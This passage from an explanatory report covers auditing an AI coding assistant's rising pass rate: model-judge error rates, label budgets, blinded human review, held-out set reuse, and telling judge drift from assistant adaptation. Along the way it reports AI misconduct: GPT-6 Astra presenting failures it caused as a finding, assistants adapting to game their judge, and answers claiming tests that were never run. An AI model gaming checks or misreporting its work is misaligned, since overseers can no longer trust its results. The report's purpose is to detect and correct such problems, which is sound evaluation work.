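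Their main result is that if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the generator is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. This limit would apply to the coding company as its assistant improved. With the original judge's error rates and an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the multiplier falls from 3.7 to 1.7.

Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in most of their experiments. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the multiplier stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, it was always below two. Having the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. These judges are old, but the proof applies to any judge, including a poorly instructed human one. This limit can mainly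 be avoided on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

A judge can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 95% of answers are good and a judge passes 95% of them at random. It agrees with the human labels 90.5% of the time and its pass rate is exactly right, but it saves no labels because its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good.

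To compare two versions of an assistant, the company can have both answer the same requests. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the share of labels saved is then roughly the squared correlation between how much better people rate one version's answer and how much better the judge rates it. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels. A judge that is good at separating strong answers from weak ones can still save few labels if it can't distinguish between two answers to the same request. On six sets of machine translations, comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using different inputs for each.

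Another way to get more from a few labels is to use them to set limits on the estimated error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) find the values of true quality and both error rates that together best fit all the data, while keeping each error rate within a range taken from the labelled sample. In the example, 24 of 80 bad answers passed, so the method would keep the false-pass rate between roughly 25% and 36%.

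This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly the same improvement as adding 10% more labels. Splitting the answers into groups by the judge's confidence, with a range for each group, lowered it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But the range must be right. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values creates a bias that more data can't remove. A company that took its range from last year's judge would again be relying on stale calibration.

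### How many labels it takes to detect a more lenient judge

The company may want to test the judge directly, by asking whether its false-pass rate has risen between two periods. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give sample-size formulas for comparing two groups. The judge's own verdicts are what the company is testing here, so they can't reduce the number of labels, and the formula becomes the classical one:

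number of bad answers per period = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

Here a and b are the old and new false-pass rates. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and asking for an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Only bad answers count, and people have to label good ones to find them:

| Change in false-pass rate | Bad answers needed per period | Labels needed if 40% of answers are bad | Labels needed if 5% are bad |
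|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 59 | 148 | 1,180 |
| 10% to 20% | 197 | 493 | 3,940 |
| 10% to 15% | 683 | 1,708 | 13,660 |

A sample of 200 labels per period is therefore enough to detect the drop in specificity from 0.90 to 0.70 while 40% of answers are bad. It would probably miss a drop to 0.85, which would add two points to the pass rate. As the assistant improves and gives fewer bad answers, the test needs far more labels to detect the same drop, but that drop also adds less to the pass rate.

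The company needs far fewer labelled bad answers when only the judge has changed, because the old and new judges can score the same ones. If the new judge passes every bad answer that the old one passed, plus some others, about 32 bad answers are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 30% in the share that pass, and about 150 are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. A new version of the assistant writes different bad answers, so the company has to find and label those before it can tell whether more of them pass.

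## Designing a held-out human review

All of these corrections depend on the human labels being correct, so the company also has to decide how people will produce them. In a held-out human review, people judge a sample of outputs, and nobody uses their verdicts to train or tune the assistant or the judge. A study of AI-written code that METR published in March 2026 shows what such a review can reveal and how hard it is to run well.

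### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

A patch can pass SWE-bench Verified's tests and still be one the project would reject. To measure how often this happens, METR recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

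METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the problem arose, so that the maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. METR sent the patches in waves, with no task appearing twice in a wave, and found no sign that the maintainers became harsher or more lenient as tasks were repeated.

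Maintainers sometimes refuse good work, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that patches are bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. All the human patches pass the automated tests, so the automated scores need no adjustment.

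On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. METR repeated the comparison in several ways:

| Comparison | Gap between tests and maintainers, in points | Yearly growth of the gap, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted for the baseline | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
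| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

Some of the gap comes from a difference in standards. The maintainers rejected patches for poor style as well as for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, while the maintainers' acceptance rate barely changed. Many of the newer model's patches passed the tests, but the maintainers still found the code too poor to merge. Whether those are false passes depends on whether the pass rate is meant to measure how many patches fix the problem or how many are ready to merge.

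### How much the baseline can carry

Dividing by 0.68 applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the maintainers' decisions, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and perfect specificity. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the true gap is larger.

The baseline also rests on only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is about 13 points either way. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The published averages imply that the adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the baseline were at the bottom of that range and about 30 if it were at the top. Some gap almost certainly exists, but its size is less certain than a standard error of 2.7 suggests.

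The blinding was also imperfect. Maintainers might have recognised a human patch because it was already part of their project, and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. If recognition made them kinder to the human patches, METR's adjustment was too small and the gap is overstated. Two other choices may have made the gap look smaller. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, because it could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on old code, and this may have made them more trusting. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

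METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption using the 31 failed patches, which came from 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. But METR did not pick those patches at random, and finding one such task in 27 is consistent with a true rate of almost one in five.

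### Why the slower improvement is weak evidence

A constant gap between the test pass rate and the reviewers' acceptance rate has little effect on comparisons over time. But if the gap is growing, part of any rise in the test score comes from patches that pass the tests but that reviewers reject.

In METR's main comparison, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. The 95% interval for that difference, about −1 to +20, includes zero. With only five models, the trend also depends heavily on which ones are included. Leaving out GPT-5, which did not lead this benchmark at its release, cut the difference to 4.1 points and more than doubled the standard error. On scikit-learn, acceptance improved faster than the test scores.

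METR also converted both results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when automated tests judge the work, but half of those that take about 8 minutes when maintainers judge it. The interval for the estimated difference in doubling time ran from −158 to +2 months, which METR calls hard to take seriously. The study is good evidence that test pass rates overstate how many patches a project would accept, but only weak evidence that the overstatement is growing.

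METR does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, since better prompting might fix many of the style problems. It also does not treat the comparison with human patches as fair, because the models had one attempt and human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR still thinks benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but warns against reading a 60% score as the share of real problems an agent can resolve. All five models are more than a year old, and maintainers' standards may shift as they see more AI-written code.

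### When top-ranked models fail human grading

Human grading can also show that models at the top of an automated index still fall short of a working standard. Epoch AI has been giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round with 11 tasks and six models. People graded the results against the rubric they would use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each.

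The next round, in November, covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The index may still fairly summarize what its benchmarks test, but a company deciding whether to give a model this kind of work would learn more from the human grading.

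Epoch's rubric gives partial credit, which can show progress that a pass or fail would hide. But partial credit is easy to misread. Hong and colleagues stress that a 65% score is still a failed task, because the missing items may be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A checker that looked only for a clearly stated finding would have given Astra credit for this one.

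Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably on most first attempts. That makes sense for a test of what remains hard, but anyone comparing scores over time has to recalculate the old average without that task.

Human grading can also show improvement. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI agents' work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent at the benchmark's release matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Fable 5 now does so on 15.8%. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the gain may not be entirely due to the model.

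### A weekly review in a running product

A study like METR's provides one measurement, but a company whose assistant keeps changing needs them regularly. Netflix uses language models to write short explanations of why it recommends a title, and a model judge decides which ones its members see. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks that judge. During a five-week trial, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people reviewed about 300 of them.

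The weekly sample includes explanations that passed at once, ones that passed after revision and ones the judge finally rejected. It includes extra explanations for newly added titles, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. The proportions stay the same each week so that changes in them don't affect the results. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority verdict counts as correct.

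Netflix then compares the judge with the people. It calculates how well the judge and each rater match the majority, and raises an alert if

judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation across raters

Suppose three raters correctly reject 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 5 points, so the judge has to reject at least 80%, which is two standard deviations below the average. The limit falls when the week's examples are hard, because people disagree more, but it also falls when the raters get careless. If their scores were 95%, 80% and 65%, the average would be 80% and the standard deviation 15 points, and a judge that rejected only half of the bad explanations would not raise an alert. A company using this rule should therefore track the raters' disagreement as a separate warning sign.

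The judge stayed within the limits on every measure throughout the trial. The trial lasted only five weeks, and because no alert went off, it didn't test the planned response. The people reading the samples found problems that didn't show up in the agreement scores. Some explanations met every required criterion but were confusing, and some compared stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judge follow.

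Revising both together keeps them consistent, but the company then can't tell from their agreement whether the standard has changed. To find out, it would need to have people re-rate some old explanations under the new guidelines.

### Choosing and presenting the sample

The coding company can combine the best parts of these designs. Its sample should include both answers the judge passed and answers it failed, chosen at random within each group. At a 95% pass rate, a purely random sample of 200 answers would include only about ten fails. The company can review more fails than that, as long as it then weights each group by its share of all answers.

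Suppose the original judge passes 61% of answers, and engineers review 150 passes and 150 fails. They find 140 good answers among the passes and 12 among the fails. Half of the sample is good, but that figure describes the sampling plan more than the assistant. The correct estimate is

0.61 × 140/150 + 0.39 × 12/150 = 60%

The engineers should not know how the judge ruled on an answer. If they do, they may defer to it, and their labels will then overstate the judge's accuracy. They also should not know when the answer was written or which version of the assistant wrote it, because someone who worked on the new version may expect it to be better. Hiding this information can require editing the answers themselves. METR removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches, partly because they could have biased maintainers against work that was otherwise fine. To test the blinding, the company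 can ask the engineers at the end to guess which version wrote each answer. If they guess much better than chance, their expectations may have influenced their verdicts.

Each batch should mix old answers with new ones. If January's engineers judged January's answers and June's engineers judge June's, a difference could come from the answers or from the engineers. When the same people judge both sets in the same week, without knowing which answers are old, a shift in their standards affects both sets and largely cancels out of the comparison. If the old answers already have labels, comparing those with the new labels also shows whether reviewers' standards have drifted. It helps if the reviewers have not seen the old answers before.

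Each batch should include some answers with known errors. Engineers can make them by adding a bug to correct code and confirming with a test that it now fails. The company can use these planted errors to measure how many bad answers the reviewers miss. They also keep bad answers common enough that reviewers still expect them. If the reviewers catch 34 out of 40, their estimated catch rate is about 85%, with an interval from 71% to 93%. The company can then correct the reviewers' approval rate just as it corrects the judge's. It has to exclude the planted answers when it estimates the assistant's quality.

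Artificial bugs may be easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes, so a reviewer who catches all of them could still miss the kind of error the assistant tends to make. Answers that passed review but later failed in use are a better test, if the company has enough of them. METR used 47 human patches to measure the opposite error, which is rejecting work that was once good enough. If a batch includes both known failures and previously accepted work, the company can tell whether reviewers have become more accurate or are simply accepting or rejecting more of everything.

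Two engineers should judge at least part of the sample separately, with a third settling disagreements. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the two disagree on 18% of answers, and the final verdict is right about 97% of the time. Settling 200 answers this way takes about 436 reviews. Using those reviews to label 436 answers once each would give a narrower confidence interval but a less accurate estimate. Real reviewers share training and habits, so the gain in accuracy is probably smaller than this. Netflix measures disagreement among its three raters every week, but METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers without overlap, so it had no direct measure of how often they disagreed.

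Keeping the labels out of training also means keeping them out of less obvious kinds of tuning. An engineer who rewrites the assistant's prompt to fix the failures found in the week's review is tuning the assistant on those labels. A manager who picks the better of two versions by its review score is doing the same. Both are sensible, but those labels can no longer give an unbiased measure of the resulting version.

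Netflix handles this by using each weekly sample of labels twice, first to measure the judge and then as part of the data for tuning it. The measurement is fair because the judge has not yet been tuned on those examples. After any retuning, Kong and colleagues would need a new sample to tell whether the judge had improved.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A labelled set can lose its value even if nobody trains on it, because each result influences the next decision. Suppose the company tries 50 wordings of the judge's instructions, and the judge's true rate of agreement with the engineers is 80% for every wording. On a set of 200 labelled answers, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best of the 50 would score about 86%. The company would choose that wording and expect 86% agreement on new answers,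 but get 80%.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated a stronger version of this. They generated 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 for the held-out set. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label of +1 or −1, all random, so no method could predict the label better than a coin flip.

The simulated analyst followed an ordinary procedure. It picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, then kept those that correlated in the same direction in the held-out set. About 500 attributes should pass that test by chance. Each has an apparent correlation of only about 0.015, but these chance correlations added up when the analyst predicted the label by a vote across all 500. Accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set and 50% on fresh data.

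The analyst used the held-out set to choose the attributes and then again to test the result, without ever training on it in the usual sense. Reuse makes small sets unreliable much sooner, because chance correlations are larger in them. With 200 held-out examples instead of 10,000, the same procedure would report an accuracy of about 99%.

If the company fixes all its versions before it looks at any results, a modest increase in labels is enough. *ease.ml/meter*, a system for managing this problem that its developers describe in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), builds on a standard bound for the size of a test set:

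number of labels ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

Here T is the number of versions, ε is the permitted error, and δ is the permitted chance that any estimate is off by more than ε. For an error of five percentage points and a 5% chance, one version needs 738 labels and 20 versions need 1,337. The bound is cautious because it holds for any data. An ordinary 95% interval of plus or minus five points needs about 380 labels.

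When each version depends on the results of the last, 1,337 labels are no longer enough for this guarantee. Using a new test set for each of the 20 versions restores it, but requires 20 × 1,337, or about 26,700 labels. The company has new answers to sample every week, so its only cost is labelling.

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse a held-out set for longer by limiting what analysts learn from it. A program holds the labels, and the analyst submits a result from the training data. If the held-out result is close to the submitted one, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the set needs replacing. In the experiment with random labels, this method kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

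The set can be used for an enormous number of confirmations, but the number of failures it allows can grow only with the square of its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that an analyst who kept proposing wrong ideas would soon reach this limit. The coding company could use a simple version without the mathematical guarantee. One person would keep the labels and tell the developers only whether the judge's corrected pass rate is within five percentage points of the human result. The company would count the "no" answers and replace the set after an agreed number.

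### Combining the tests

To explain a rise, the company needs to have kept some records. For January and June, it should have a random sample of requests and answers, along with the judge's model version and instructions. The audit then has four steps:

1. Have January's judge and June's judge both score the answers from both months, more than once if their verdicts vary.
2. Sort the requests into groups fixed in advance, and reweight each month's results to the same mix.
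3. Have people label fresh random samples of both months' answers in one blinded batch.
4. For each group and month, calculate the share of good answers and the judge's error rates.

Suppose the pass rate has risen from 61% to 74.2%. In January, half of the requests were easy, and in June 70% were. The labels show that the assistant still answers 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones well, so it hasn't improved at either. The sensitivity is still 0.95. But the false-pass rate has risen from 10% to 30%. Combining each false-pass rate with each mix gives:

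| False-pass rate | Easy requests | Hard requests | Overall, 50% easy | Overall, 70% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 44% | 61% | 67.8% |
| 30% | 82% | 56% | 69% | 74.2% |

Changing the mix of requests first raises the pass rate from 61% to 67.8%, and the extra false passes then raise it to 74.2%, so the mix accounts for 6.8 points and false passes for 6.4. Changing the false-pass rate first raises the pass rate from 61% to 69%, and the mix then raises it to 74.2%, so false passes account for 8.0 points and the mix for 5.2. In either order, the two changes account for the full 13.2-point increase, so none of it comes from better work on either kind of request.

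The results differ because only bad answers can become false passes. With January's mix, 40% of answers are bad, so passing an extra 20% of them adds 8.0 points. With June's easier mix, only 32% are bad, so the same change in the judge's errors adds 6.4. The change in mix also adds less under the higher false-pass rate, because the judge now passes so many bad answers to hard requests that easy requests pass only 26 points more often than hard ones, instead of 34. The 1.6 points that can be attributed to either cause arise only because both changed.

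Neither order is more correct. The company can average the results of the two orders, as Kitagawa's method does, which attributes 6.0 points to the mix and 7.2 to false passes. It should choose a rule before seeing the numbers, since someone who wanted to blame the judge could otherwise pick the order that attributes 8.0 points to false passes.

Users receive more good answers in June because the requests are easier, but the share of passed answers that are bad has risen from about 7% to 13%.

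### Finding the source of the false passes

The false-pass rate could have risen because the judge changed or because the assistant adapted to it. Scoring both months' answers with both judges separates the two. The last row of the table reweights June's answers to January's mix:

| Answers | If the judge changed: January's judge | If the judge changed: June's judge | If the assistant adapted: January's judge | If the assistant adapted: June's judge |
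|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 61% | 69% | 61% | 61% |
| June | 67.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| June, reweighted | 61% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

If the judge changed, switching from January's judge to June's raises both months' scores by the same eight points after reweighting. If the assistant adapted, both judges give the same scores, and June's answers score eight points higher than January's. A company may find some of both effects, and noise in the verdicts will make them harder to distinguish. If the provider has withdrawn January's judge, the company can still use its stored verdicts on January's answers, but it can't find out how that judge would have scored June's.

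A real improvement would produce the same figures as adaptation. If the assistant now answered about 85% of easy requests and 54% of hard ones well, and the judge still passed 10% of bad answers, the pass rates would again be 82% and 56%. More scoring with these two judges can't distinguish the two explanations, so the company needs the labels from the third step.

The company can use those labels most efficiently by measuring how often the checker passes bad answers. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, detecting a rise in this false-pass rate from 10% to 30% takes about 150 labels from each month, with equal numbers of easy and hard requests. Distinguishing a true quality of 60% from the 69% that a real improvement would imply takes about 400 if the company relies on the labels alone. Separate results for easy and hard requests would take even more.

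The answers the judge wrongly passed are worth reading as well as counting. If most of them share a feature, such as a confident summary of tests the assistant never ran, the company knows what to look for in its next sample. The table below matches audit results with their most likely causes. Several of these results can occur together, and each needs enough labels to rule out chance.

| Result of the audit | Likely cause | Action |
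|---|---|---|
| June's judge passes more of the same answers than January's judge did, and the labels show that the extra passes are bad | The judge became more lenient | Recalculate its error rates on the labelled answers, and rescore past answers before comparing months |
| June's judge passes more of the same answers, and the labels show that the extra passes are good | The judge became more accurate | Keep the new judge, but do not count the rise as progress by the assistant |
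| The rise disappears after reweighting | Easier requests | Report each group's pass rate and a rate with fixed weights |
| New answers score higher with both judges, more of them are good, and the false-pass rate is steady | The assistant improved | Accept the new version, and keep the labels as the next baseline |
| New answers score higher with both judges, no more of them are good, and the false-pass rate is up | Adaptation through training or selection | Stop optimising against this judge, repair it using the false passes, and test the repair on new labels |
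| New answers score higher only with June's judge, which treats old answers as January's judge did | The new judge favours a feature of the new answers | Rely on human labels until the company finds the feature |
| Reviewers now approve old answers they once refused, or miss more planted errors | The reviewers became more lenient | Retrain them, and compare months only within the same blinded batch |
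| The score rises on a labelled set that the team has used many times, but not on a fresh sample | A worn-out held-out set | Move the old set to tuning and label a new one |
| The judges and reviewers disagree, and the intervals are too wide to show a pattern | Too little evidence | Label more answers before crediting the assistant with the rise |
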